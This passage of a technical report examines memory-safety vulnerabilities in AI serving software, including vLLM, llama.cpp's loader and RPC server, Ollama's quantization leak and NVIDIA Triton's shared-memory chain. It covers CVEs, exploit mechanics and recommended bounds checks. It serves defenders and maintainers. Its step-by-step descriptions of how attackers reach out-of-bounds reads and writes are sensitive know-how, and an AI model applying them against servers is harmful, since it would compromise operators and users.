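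The scores for CVE-2026-56340 also differ. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, counted high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, for a score of 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0. NVD (2026) counted only a loss of availability, for a score of 7.5 under version 3.1. The two versions use different formulas, but the main disagreement is over whether an attacker could do more than crash the server. The advisories describe code execution as possible but report no case of it. VulnCheck's assumption is the safer one for an out-of-bounds write whose values the attacker chooses.

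For its new check, vLLM turned on PyTorch's validation by changing a process-wide setting, then restored the previous value afterwards. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes how two tensors loading at the same time could interfere with each other.

| Step | First load | Second load | Shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | remembers "off", turns checks on | | on |
| 2 | | remembers "on", turns checks on | on |
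| 3 | finishes, restores "off" | | off |
| 4 | | loads its tensor unchecked | off |

A client could trigger this by sending several embeddings together, since vLLM loaded them concurrently. The flaw affected versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, and again only servers with prompt embeddings turned on. It scores 6.3 under CVSS 4.0, which rates the harm to availability as slight. That rating seems low given that the bad tensor reaches the same conversion as in the first flaw, although the attacker has to get the timing right.

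vLLM now puts a lock around the setting, so that only one load at a time can change it, and requires every part of the program that loads such tensors to use the locked version. This works as long as no other code changes the setting directly. If vLLM compared the indices with the shape in its own function, it would not depend on a shared setting at all, but it would then have to maintain the rules for each sparse format. Either way, valid indices do not limit how much memory the dense tensor needs, for which vLLM has a separate test.

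### A negative count in llama.cpp

A program can also compute an invalid index from a count. llama.cpp's server keeps a conversation's tokens in a context of limited length. When the context is full, the server can discard some older tokens and move the later ones down to make room. A client can set the number to discard in the `n_discard` field.

In simplified form, each remaining token moves to its old position minus n_discard. In a context of eight tokens, at positions 0 to 7, discarding three moves the last token from 7 to 4. If n_discard is −3, the subtraction adds three and moves the last token to position 10, outside the block. The range of tokens to remove also ends before it starts.

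The server took the number from the request without checking its sign. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-21869*, this caused out-of-bounds writes whenever the context filled up, which could crash the process or possibly let an attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) published the flaw on 7 January 2026 with a score of 8.8, when no fix was available.

The developers have since fixed it. According to llama.cpp's *server* release note for build b8908, the server now replaces a negative value with zero as soon as it parses the request. This is harmless because zero already meant that the server should choose how much to discard. Replacing a negative sparse index with zero would silently move an element to another place in the tensor, so the server should return an error in that case.

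Debian instead cites a much earlier build, b6890, for the fix and lists its own package as fixed from version 7593. This is hard to reconcile with a later release note that names the same CVE. Debian's testing and unstable packages have since reached versions 8941 and 9071, both newer than b8908, so they should contain the fix either way. Anyone running a build older than b8908 should upgrade to at least that version.

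### What happens on a GPU

A GPU kernel runs the same code in thousands of threads, and in a gather or scatter each thread may handle a different index. If one index is out of range, the result depends on where the address falls and whether the kernel contains a device-side assertion, which runs on the GPU.

Without an assertion, an out-of-bounds access often succeeds. *CuFuzz* (2026), a paper on testing programs for NVIDIA GPUs, compared tools for detecting such accesses to global memory, the GPU's main memory. A GPU without added protection detected none in 16 tests. The hardware can reject an address that does not belong to the process, but it does not track where one tensor ends and the next begins. PyTorch and vLLM also reserve large blocks of GPU memory and divide them up, which makes it more likely that a wrong address still belongs to the process. That address may hold model weights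 or another user's part of the KV cache, and writing to it can corrupt later answers without producing an error.

If the address does not belong to the process, the GPU reports error 700, an invalid memory address. A device-side assertion produces error 710 before the kernel touches the memory. NVIDIA's *Coverage for cuda / core / _utils / runtime_cuda_error_explanations.py* (2026) reproduces the error messages for version 13.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. According to these messages, the process must restart after either error before it can continue using CUDA.

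| Out-of-range index | Effect |
|---|---|
| No assertion, address belongs to the process | The kernel reads or overwrites the wrong data |
| No assertion, address does not belong to it | Error 700, and the process must restart |
| Device-side assertion | Error 710, and the process must restart |
| Test on the CPU before the kernel starts | One request fails |

A process has to restart because the failure affects more than the kernel that caused it. After error 710, all the process's existing GPU allocations are invalid, including the weights and the KV cache. After error 700, any further work on the GPU returns the same error. The CPU normally starts a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish, so the error may appear only during a later, unrelated call. By then the engine may be unable to identify the request that caused it. With continuous batching, requests from many users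 may have been in the same batch, and they all fail.

A GPU assertion that a client can trigger therefore has the same drawback as TensorFlow's CHECK macro. A kernel can instead skip the bad index and record an error for the CPU to read later, which keeps the process alive but makes the CPU wait for the result. Testing the client's indices before they reach the GPU is simpler.

PyTorch's sparse checks can also cause this problem. When PyTorch's developers enabled the checks everywhere, the errors they saw included device-side assertions. vLLM avoids the problem by loading prompt embeddings into CPU memory, where a failed check produces an error that the server can return to the client.

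### What it costs to check every access

Researchers have tried to catch out-of-bounds accesses on GPUs automatically instead of relying on the author of each kernel. Their methods differ in speed and in what they detect. Compute Sanitizer, an NVIDIA debugging tool, marks areas next to each block of memory and reports an error when the program touches one. In the *CuFuzz* tests, it caught overflows that ran on from the end of a block but missed individual reads and writes that landed beyond the marked area.

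That gap is serious for indices because a bad index usually skips past the memory right next to the block. A tripwire four elements wide after the 12-element block above would cover offsets 12 to 15, so it would not catch the write at offset 17. *CuFuzz* reports the same weakness in AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool for CPU programs. In tests on three GPU platforms, *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) also found systematic gaps in what Compute Sanitizer detects.

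Two research systems, cuCatch and GPUShield, record where each block of memory begins and ends and compare every access with those limits. Both caught all 16 errors in global memory. GPUShield does not guard shared memory, a small, fast area that groups of threads use together, so it caught none of the 12 errors there.

cuCatch works on existing GPUs but makes programs much slower. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) gives its overhead as up to 3.2× in running time and 2× in memory. For a language model the memory may be the bigger problem, since the weights and KV cache often fill most of the GPU. GPUShield is faster but needs changes to the hardware, as does GPUArmor, for which Ibn Ziad, Damani and Stephenson (2025), in *GPUArmor*, measured an average slowdown of 2.3% on modern GPU workloads. A version that does not require recompiling the programs slowed them by 2.2%.

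| Method | Works on existing GPUs | Slowdown | Jumps past the end of a global-memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | yes | high | missed |
| cuCatch | yes | up to 3.2× | caught |
| GPUShield | no | low | caught |
| GPUArmor | no | 2.3% on average | not in the *CuFuzz* comparison |

The figures for cuCatch and GPUArmor are not directly comparable, since one is a maximum and the other an average, but the difference is large enough to suggest that hardware support would make constant checking practical. However, no GPU on sale has the necessary hardware changes, and *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* warns that manufacturers may never adopt them.

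All the existing tools in that paper's comparison also miss errors that cross from one part of an allocation to another. This matters for serving engines, which place many tensors in one large block. A tool that checks accesses only against the limits of the whole block would not detect a write from one user's part of the KV cache into another's.

### Checking only what comes from outside

This overhead comes from checking every memory access in every kernel. Checking a client's indices once, when they arrive, takes much less work. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 2,000 comparisons, because each token's index is compared with zero and with the size of the embedding table. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so these comparisons would add no noticeable delay.

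Checking the indices of a sparse tensor takes more work but is still manageable. Suppose a client sends embeddings for 1,000 tokens with 4,096 values each, and lists every value as a separate element. The server must check about 4.1 million positions, each with two coordinates. Comparing every coordinate with a lower and an upper bound takes about 16 million comparisons. At a billion simple comparisons per second, a cautious estimate for one processor core, that takes about 16 milliseconds. Converting the tensor to dense form requires reading the same positions anyway.

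The performance argument for skipping checks is stronger for tensors created inside a program. Most sparse tensors in PyTorch come from its own operations or from the user's code, and a long computation may create thousands of them. Checking each one would take time and would mostly find bugs that tests could have found earlier. PyTorch can reasonably leave the checks off in this case, provided that developers turn them on during testing.

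The argument is weaker for loading. A program typically loads a file once and then uses it for much longer, so the check is a small part of the total running time. Files are also where data from a stranger is most likely to enter. PyTorch's defaults were better before version 2.8.0, when it fully validated tensors loaded from a file but did not check those built inside the program. PyTorch could restore those defaults and let people who load large files of their own turn validation off, so that the default would risk a slow load instead of a corrupted server.

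Until that happens, each program that accepts tensors has to do the checking itself, and its developers have to know every place where outside data comes in. vLLM's developers knew about the danger and still needed three releases to make one check reliable.

Checks at the boundary also miss an index that a kernel miscalculates from valid input, as the TensorFlow Lite convolution in the previous section did. Developers have to find those errors by running the kernels under a memory checker before release, preferably one that compares each access with the limits of the memory block. In production, device-side assertions are still useful for indices that no client can set directly, because a restart is better than continuing with damaged weights or another user's data.

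## Model files that misstate their own size

A model file also comes from outside the system, and it can describe hundreds of tensors. The loader uses the file to determine where each tensor's data starts and how long it is. Before using these values, the loader can check them against the file's real length, which the operating system reports. Several widely used loaders have left out some of these checks.

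### The layout of a GGUF file

GGUF is the model format of llama.cpp and of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the format, puts the contents in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the model's architecture |
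| Tensor descriptions | For each tensor, its name, number of dimensions, shape, element type and offset |
| Data | The weights |

Each string in the metadata begins with its length, a 64-bit integer, and each array gives its number of elements in the same way. A program has to read the entries in order because each length determines where the next entry begins.

A tensor's offset is the distance in bytes from the start of the data part to the tensor's first byte. It must be a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value.

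A tensor's description does not give its size in bytes, so the loader must compute it from the shape and element type. F32 takes four bytes per number and F16 takes two. Quantized types pack lower-precision weights into blocks, for instance 32 numbers in 18 bytes, so each row must contain a whole number of blocks.

Suppose a file is 10,000 bytes long and its data part starts at byte 2,048. A tensor of shape (64, 64) and type F16 has 4,096 elements, so it needs 8,192 bytes. If its offset is 4,096, it starts at byte 6,144 of the file, where only 3,856 bytes remain, 4,336 fewer than the tensor needs.

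### Comparing declared sizes with the real file

A GGUF loader should make at least these checks:

| Value in the file | Condition to check |
|---|---|
| Number of tensors or metadata entries | The rest of the file is long enough to hold that many |
| Length of a string or array | The contents fit in the bytes that remain |
| Alignment | It is a multiple of 8, greater than zero and below a fixed maximum |
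| Number of dimensions | It is at most 4, the format's current maximum |
| Element type | The format defines it |
| Shape | The size in bytes does not overflow |
| Offset | It is a multiple of the alignment and lies within the data part |
| Offset and size together | The tensor ends no later than the file |

Every tensor description takes up at least 24 bytes, even with an empty name and no dimensions. If 1,000 bytes of the file remain, they can hold at most 41 descriptions. A loader that doesn't check the declared count against this limit may reserve memory for millions of descriptions that the file doesn't contain.

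The last check in the table needs some care, because adding the offset to the size can itself overflow. Subtraction avoids this if the tests come in the right order:

```
function check_range(offset, size, data_start, file_length):
    if data_start > file_length:
        return error("no data part")
    available = file_length − data_start
    if offset > available:
        return error("tensor starts after the end of the file")
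    if size > available − offset:
        return error("tensor is longer than the file")
    return ok
```

All four values here are non-negative. In the example, 7,952 bytes are available and 3,856 remain after the offset. The tensor needs 8,192, so the function returns an error.

Some loaders gained such checks only recently. A change proposed in June 2026 for candle, Hugging Face's Rust machine-learning library, compares each declared size with the bytes remaining in the file before allocating memory or reading data. An early draft replaced an overflowing sum with the largest possible number. The code still rejected the file, but with a misleading error about its length, so the contributor changed it to report the overflow.

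oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a post by one reporter to a public mailing list, lists several limits as missing or too generous in llama.cpp's GGUF readers. They concern the alignment, string lengths and element types. The Python reader also lacked the limit on dimensions that the C++ reader had. The reporter rated the alignment problem critical, although the overflow it describes affects 32-bit systems. The post appeared on the day of discovery, before llama.cpp's developers could confirm or dispute it, so it is more useful as a list of checks than as evidence of exploitable flaws.

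A bad header field has crashed servers before. OSV's *CVE-2025-0317* (2025) describes a division by zero in Ollama's padding function, in versions up to 0.3.14. The specification defines padding using the remainder after division by the alignment, so an alignment of zero probably caused the error.

### Repeated overflows in llama.cpp's loader

These comparisons work only if the loader computes the size correctly. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298* describes an overflow in the llama.cpp function that computes a tensor's size in bytes. For certain dimensions, the function returned a size much smaller than the real one, and the tensor passed validation. The developers fixed this in build b7824.

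Another overflow took two attempts to fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), published in July with a severity score of 8.9, records it in the function that reads GGUF files, where it could lead to reads and writes outside a block of memory. The first fix missed other places in the same source file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940*, an overflow in that file still made the loader allocate too small a block, and the loader then copied at least 528 bytes of attacker-controlled data from the model file past the end of the block. The developers fixed this in build b8146.

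### How Ollama leaked its memory

The flaw in Ollama was simpler because the server never compared the size stated in a model file with the data in the file. API clients can upload model files to Ollama's server, which builds models from them and, on request, quantizes the weights to reduce memory use.

The data-security company Cyera found the flaw, CVE-2026-7482. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) traces it through the conversion of the weights:

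1. The server reads a tensor's shape from the file and multiplies the dimensions to get the number of elements.
2. It passes this number to a conversion routine, along with the address of the data.
3. The routine converts that many numbers. If the data ends early, it continues into the memory that follows.
4. The server writes everything the routine converted into the new model file.

With the example tensor, the routine would convert 3,856 bytes of weights and then 4,336 bytes of whatever else the process had stored there.

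An attacker could obtain the memory that Ollama read out of bounds, because it became part of a model and Ollama can upload models to a registry that the attacker runs. Many other out-of-bounds reads do little more than crash a program, because the attacker never sees the data. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) notes that neither creating nor uploading a model required authentication.

According to OSV, the leaked memory could include environment variables, API keys, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and other users' conversations. Cyera recovered users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables in a test. It also says engineers often connect coding tools such as Claude Code to Ollama, so those tools' output passes through the same memory.

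Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. It says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but according to OSV and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the default allows connections only from the same machine. Ollama's Docker image does listen on all interfaces, which may explain the disagreement. Some of the 300,000 servers were probably not vulnerable, because the fix was more than two months old when Cyera published its findings.

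Ollama's developers added the missing comparison on 24 February 2026. According to the message in Ollama's *Commit graph*, the server now checks tensor sizes against the shape when it quantizes a model. GitLab links this change to CVE-2026-7482 and lists 0.17.1 as the fixed version. Upgrading does not undo earlier leaks, so Cyera also advises anyone who had an exposed server to replace that server's keys and passwords.

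OSV's list of affected releases, which goes back to 0.0.1, is probably too broad, because the source file with the conversion code dates only from May 2025, when Ollama's developers moved part of the quantization work into Go. According to an AI agent's analysis published in *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), ggml's C++ loader already had the missing check. If so, Ollama's developers left it out when they wrote their own loader.

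### Whether the fix covers CVE-2026-5757

CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) almost certainly describes the same flaw under another number, CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, attributes the flaw to the same missing comparison in the quantization code and describes the same use of a registry to extract the leaked memory. It had failed to reach the vendor, and its note of 22 April 2026 stated that no patch was available, about two months after the fix.

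No public record for CVE-2026-5757 lists a fixed version, but version 0.17.1 very probably fixes the leak described in both reports. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-5757*, lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, which is older than 0.17.1. CERT/CC asks Ollama to validate tensor metadata against the actual size of the data before any memory operation. Cyera describes the patch in nearly the same terms, saying that it compares element counts with buffer sizes before quantization starts.

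The fix may not cover everything in MITRE's entry, which also lists missing authentication and a "use after free", an error in which a program uses memory it has already released. A size check would not add authentication or prevent a use after free. However, CERT/CC's note does not describe a use after free, so that label may be wrong.

Fedora's tracker also leaves open whether the flaw remains. Sharma (2026) opened the entry *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* in July, and it still listed no fixed version in mid-August. That is weak evidence that the flaw remains, since the entry includes a request for the package's maintainers to find out whether it affects them.

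The lists of affected versions could mislead an operator. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5757* repeats NVD's range, which ends at 0.13.5. A scanner that checked only this CVE would pass version 0.17.0, although OSV lists that version as vulnerable to CVE-2026-7482. Operators should install 0.17.1 or later, whichever CVE they look up.

NVD gives CVE-2026-5757 a score of 7.5, while Red Hat gives CVE-2026-7482 a 9.1. The scores differ only because NVD counts no harm to availability and Red Hat counts high harm. However, Red Hat describes the denial of service as limited in its written explanation, which would lower its score to 8.2.

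### Why a memory-safe language did not help

The Ollama server code that creates models is written in Go, a memory-safe language. Go programs usually handle arrays through slices, which contain an address and a length. Go checks every index against that length, and if the index is too large, the program stops with an error called a panic. A loop that ran past the end of the weights would normally have crashed Ollama without leaking anything.

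Go also includes a package called `unsafe` for operations that the language cannot check. According to CERT/CC, Ollama used the package's `Slice` function, which builds a slice from an address and a length. Go cannot verify that the address holds that much valid data. For the example tensor, the function would return a slice of 4,096 elements when the data contains only 1,928. Go would still check each index, but against the false length.

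A C routine from ggml does the conversion. It receives an address and a count and checks neither. Go's protection ends when the program passes raw memory to C code, so the Go code has to check the size first.

According to Cyera, this is the only place where Ollama uses the `unsafe` package. That partly supports the case for memory-safe languages, because a reviewer who searched for `unsafe` would have had very little code to examine. In a C++ loader, any line that handles an address could contain the same error.

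Memory safety does not limit how much memory a program requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama's metadata parser, which used declared lengths and counts as allocation sizes without checking them against the rest of the file. A Go program cannot recover when it runs out of memory, so the whole server stops. The entry does not name a fixed version.

### The stricter rules of safetensors

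PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when loaded. That is a different problem from a file misstating its size.

A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte integer that gives the length of the header. The header is JSON text, and the tensor data follows it. For each tensor, the header gives an element type, a shape and two offsets that mark where the data begins and ends. An example tensor in Hugging Face's documentation has type F16 and shape (1, 16, 256). Its 4,096 elements take two bytes each, so its offsets must differ by exactly 8,192 bytes.

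The format limits the header to 100 MB, so a false header length can't make a program parse unlimited text. It also requires the first tensor to start at offset 0, each later one to start where the previous one ended, and the last one to end where the file does, which leaves no gaps or overlaps in the data. If a file meets these requirements and the size calculations do not overflow, its tensors need exactly as many bytes as its data part contains.

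The library did not enforce all of this at first. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing it for EleutherAI, an AI research group. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, none of high severity.

The auditors' most notable finding was that the library checked whether tensors followed one another but did not compare the last offset with the amount of data. A file with too little data loaded normally, and the program crashed when it used the missing tensor. A file with too much data could contain a second model in another format, which a different program might load instead. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors published their report as a file that is both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive.

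The library's size calculation could also overflow, because Rust does not check for this in release builds. These errors resemble Ollama's but did less harm, because the core library contained no unsafe code and Rust halted the program before an out-of-bounds access could read anything.

The auditors also reported a problem with names that occur twice in a header. The JSON standard does not specify which entry a parser should use. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, Python's own JSON parser keeps the last entry, and at least one other parser keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file. The auditors suggested replacing JSON with a binary header in the long term, but Hugging Face responded to this finding by improving the documentation.

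Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. The remaining one concerned tensors with no elements. Hugging Face banned them, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

Two unconfirmed bug-bounty reports from 2026 return to these subjects. *SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass* says that the library lets an empty tensor share an offset with another tensor, but still rejects overlaps between tensors that contain data. An empty tensor has no bytes to read, so this alone should not cause a memory error. *safetensors-poc* reports that another part of the library still computes a size without checking for overflow. This could be more serious, but it should again cause only a crash as long as the core library contains no unsafe code.

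Some programs use their own safetensors readers, and not all of these enforce the format's rules. A report on safetensors-cpp, an independent library, describes a function that does not compare a tensor's shape with its range of data, which can lead to an out-of-bounds read. A report on Ollama's model converter says that its safetensors reader allocated memory based on a declared length, and that a fix proposed in July 2026 was still waiting for approval. Choosing safetensors over GGUF therefore protects a server only if its reader enforces the format's rules.

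## Tensors passed between processes and machines

A process can also receive tensors from another part of the same system. The sender is usually a copy of the same software, so developers have often checked these tensors less carefully than the ones in requests and model files.

### Why engines split their work

Many models are too big for one device. At two bytes each, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, while NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. llama.cpp can spread a model over several machines. The main machine uses the other machines' GPUs through a program called rpc-server, which runs on each of them. By default, llama.cpp divides the weights and the KV cache in proportion to each device's memory, so a device with 24 GB gets three times as much as one with 8 GB.

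Engines also split work between processes on one machine. Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, has a C++ core. According to *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, this core uses a separate "stub" process to run the model's own code. An error in that code therefore need not crash the whole server.

### Sharing memory and sending messages

Processes normally can't read each other's memory, but the operating system can give two of them access to the same region. On Linux, the region has a name, like a file. The sender writes a tensor into it, then sends the receiver a short message with the region's name and the tensor's offset, shape and element type. The receiver reads the tensor in place, which saves a lot of copying. A batch of 16 colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, stored as four-byte numbers, takes up about 201 MB. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second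 network would take about 0.16 seconds.

The receiver has to check that the tensor fits inside the memory region, just as a loader checks that a tensor fits inside its file. It also has to check that the sender is allowed to use that region. A GGUF loader doesn't need this second check, because a tensor in a model file can only refer to data in the same file.

Shared memory doesn't work between machines, so engines send messages instead. A remote procedure call (RPC) is a message that makes another process run a function and return the result. *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Chris Rohlf, 2025) describes llama.cpp's version. Each message contains a command, the size of the body and the body, which may include descriptions of tensors. A description includes the tensor's shape and element type, a buffer field that identifies a block of memory on the server, and a data pointer,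 which is the address where the tensor starts.

The client gets these addresses by asking the server to allocate a buffer. The server replies with the buffer's real memory address, which the client includes in later messages. Rohlf objected that this could defeat address space layout randomization (ASLR), in which the operating system places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses so that attackers don't know which addresses to target. He proposed that the server instead give the client a random number and use it to look up the address in a table. Two advisories from 2026 still mention clients learning addresses from the server, so either llama.cpp's developers did not adopt the change or it left some addresses visible.

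Within a single program, one function can pass an address to another without checks because the program created the address itself. llama.cpp's protocol sends much the same C structures over a network. Checking their contents again probably seemed unnecessary because an unmodified client returns only addresses that the server gave it and sizes it has already computed correctly. But the server requires no password and can't distinguish that client from an attacker's program. Rohlf thought the message-reading code was mostly sound and considered the design the bigger problem because it included neither authentication nor a sandbox.

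### Repeated gaps in llama.cpp's RPC server

The server has had serious flaws since at least 2024. Intruder's *CVE-2024-42479* describes one that let a client use the data pointer to write to any address. The flaw scored 9.8, and the developers fixed it in build b3561.

On 7 April 2025 a bug report, *Possible RCE in llama-cpp on Fedora 42* (Benatto, 2025), alerted Fedora's packagers to another flaw that could allow remote code execution. They had a corrected package within two weeks. Later that month, in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025), llama.cpp's creator added a warning to the security policy against using the RPC backend on untrusted networks. Another llama.cpp change, *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling*, replaced several assertion failures with returned errors, so that a malformed message no longer halted the server.

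In July 2025 Rohlf sent the server automatically generated messages, and it crashed almost at once. Some crashes occurred because a command referred to a buffer that the client had never allocated. In others the server ran out of memory, because it allocated whatever size the message declared for a variable-length command. A change merged that month, *GGML* (struct, 2025), made the server check for a missing buffer in the commands that read, write and copy tensors.

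The command that runs a computation graph had a similar but much more serious gap. According to MITRE's *llama.cpp* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-34159, the server skipped all bounds checks on a tensor if its buffer field was zero, so a client could read and write anywhere in the process's memory. By also using the addresses that the server gives out, the client could run its own code. The flaw scored 9.8, and an attacker needed only to reach the port. The developers fixed it in build b8492, in March 2026.

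That first fix rejected any tensor without a buffer, and a user soon reported that splitting a model across machines, the server's main purpose, no longer worked. As rgerganov (2026) explains in *rpc : proper handling of data pointers to CPU buffers*, a zero in the buffer field can be legitimate, because a graph may include tensors in the main machine's own memory, for which the remote server has no buffer. The client sent zero as the buffer of such a tensor but still sent its real data pointer, which the server could not validate. The second fix, merged on 27 March, makes the client send zero for the pointer too and makes the server validate both fields. Operators had to update both the client and the server, and one who updated only the server still got errors.

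Eight months later the bounds check failed again. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server skipped the check when a client named a tensor with zero elements as the destination of a copy. The copy could then write outside the buffer and crash the server or let the attacker run code. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-137567, in build b12658 on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed it. Faisal reports no known attacks and gives a severity score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0.

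The earliest affected build is b11450, so this flaw entered the code after the March fixes. The developers had just repaired a bounds check that one special value could disable, and a later change introduced another check with the same weakness. Faisal calls it the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks, but does not name the analysis behind that count.

Public records list other flaws in the same server that have no fixed version. CVE-2026-86317 is a reachable assertion, one that an outsider can cause to fail. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* lists the package as unfixed, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86317* (2026) lists an impact only on availability. Two records from August concern missing validation of message contents (NVD's *CVE-2026-78147 Detail*) and a null pointer (Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026)). GitHub automatically closed the reports of the assertion and the missing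 validation for inactivity, so their closed status does not show that the flaws were fixed.

### One check for every path

Several of the RPC server's flaws occurred because a zero or missing value got past a check or reached code that could not handle it. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8464* describes another example, in which the server divided by the block size of an obsolete element type.

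| Value in the message | What it can legitimately mean | Effect in the RPC server |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer, when reading, writing or copying | Nothing, since the client must allocate one first | Crash |
| No buffer, in a computation graph | The tensor is in the main machine's memory | No bounds check |
| Element type with a block size of zero | The type is obsolete | Division by zero |
| Shape with zero elements | The tensor is empty | No bounds check |

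Exceptions like these, which skip the range check for an empty tensor, are safe only if every later step also treats the tensor as empty. They often look harmless to the programmer who adds them because an empty tensor occupies no memory, but that programmer may not know all the later steps.

The missing buffer shows why each command needs the same protection. The developers added a test for it to three commands in July 2025, but the graph command went without one until March 2026. If every command had obtained its addresses from a single function, one correction would have covered all four. Such a function could look like this:

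```
function resolve(client, handle, offset, size):
    if handle not in client.buffers:
        return error("unknown buffer")
    buffer = client.buffers[handle]
    if offset < 0 or offset > buffer.length:
        return error("tensor starts outside the buffer")
    if size < 0 or size > buffer.length − offset:
        return error("tensor is longer than the buffer")
    return buffer.start + offset
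```

The handle is a random number of the kind Rohlf proposed, so the client never learns a real address and can't supply one. `client.buffers` contains only the buffers this client allocated. The server computes the size from the shape, with the overflow checks described earlier. The function applies the same check when the size is zero, so even an empty tensor must start inside one of the client's buffers.

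A copy needs two calls, one for the source and one for the destination, and both must use the number of bytes that the server will actually copy. For a tensor in the main machine's memory, the message should not contain an address. Rohlf notes that looking up a handle takes constant time on average, so the lookup would take very little time compared with the matrix multiplications that follow.

### How an error message exposed Triton's private memory

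Triton's Python backend exchanges data and messages with its stub process through a private shared-memory region. Triton also lets clients on the same machine use shared memory to avoid sending large tensors over HTTP. The client creates a region and registers its name with Triton, which then reads inputs from it and writes outputs to it.

Wiz's researchers found that a remote client could gain access to the private region through the public interface, without logging in.

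| Step | What Triton did | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| The client sends an oversized request | It returned an error containing the private region's full name | A size limit before allocation, and a filter for internal details in error messages |
| The client registers that name | It accepted the name like any other | Whether the region belongs to the client or to Triton |
| The client sends requests that use the region | It read and wrote tensors among the backend's internal data | Whether the backend's own messages and pointers are still valid |

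The third step matters because the private region also holds the structures that control communication between the backend and the stub. Some of these structures contain pointers, and a client that changed those pointers could make the backend access memory outside the region.

The region's name includes a random identifier too long to guess. The designers probably added it only to keep names unique, but because the public interface accepted any region's name, knowing the name was enough to access the region. A developer writing an error message could easily include the name as debugging information without realizing that it granted access.

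According to Wiz, the chain could let an attacker take over the server, steal its models, read users' data, change the model's answers and attack other systems on the network. Wiz describes the access to private memory in some detail but withheld the technical details of how that access leads to full control. NVIDIA's description, which NKI's *CVE-2025-23319* reproduces, also lists remote code execution as a possible result.

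CVSS normally scores each flaw by itself, and here the individual scores understate the danger of the three flaws combined. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives the oversized request 7.5. The other two flaws are an out-of-bounds write, which scores 8.1, and an out-of-bounds read, which NKI's *CVE-2025-23334* scores at 5.9. Wiz calls the combination critical, but each score is below 9.0, where the "critical" range begins, so an operator who patched only critical flaws would have left all three in place.

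Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released patches on 4 August. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both Triton and the Python backend. Even some operators who serve no Python models need the update, because several other backends use the Python backend internally.

Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Sea Security also found flaws in the same mechanisms at around the same time, through Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on widely used products. They reported two to NVIDIA in June and July 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a type of message between Triton's processes that could cause a write past the end of a buffer, which an attacker could exploit without logging in. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory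 Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes a function that loads data from shared memory. It did not properly validate what the user supplied, which could cause a read past the end of a data structure.

Both advisories say that an attacker would have to combine the flaw with others to run code, which would then have root privileges, meaning full control of the system. NVIDIA has fixed both flaws, but its September 2025 bulletin listed more in the Python backend, including another memory corruption flaw, which AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* says was fixed in version 25.08. Version 25.07 therefore blocked the attack chain Wiz had found but left other flaws in the same component.

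### Whether it is enough to keep the port private

Developers usually reply that nobody should expose an internal port. llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. The project's security policy excludes problems that arise from ignoring this advice, but it also lists the directory containing the RPC code as covered. The project has been inconsistent about publishing advisories for the RPC server. It was no longer doing so in mid-2025, according to Rohlf, but it published one for CVE-2026-34159 the following spring.

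The developers have a good case for their position. Rohlf, who found and fixed bugs in the server in his own time, agrees that it should stay off public interfaces until its design improves. The server listens only on the local machine by default, and a firewall would have stopped a stranger on the internet from using any of the RPC flaws above.

The default protects people less than it seems to, because the server's main purpose is to lend a GPU to another machine, which requires the operator to make it listen on a network address. Any compromised computer that can reach the port can then exploit these flaws. The number of people who can easily run the server is also growing. Debian's *Bug#1130261* (2026) records that by July 2026 Debian's packagers had made the RPC server available as a ready-made program, so users no longer have to compile it.

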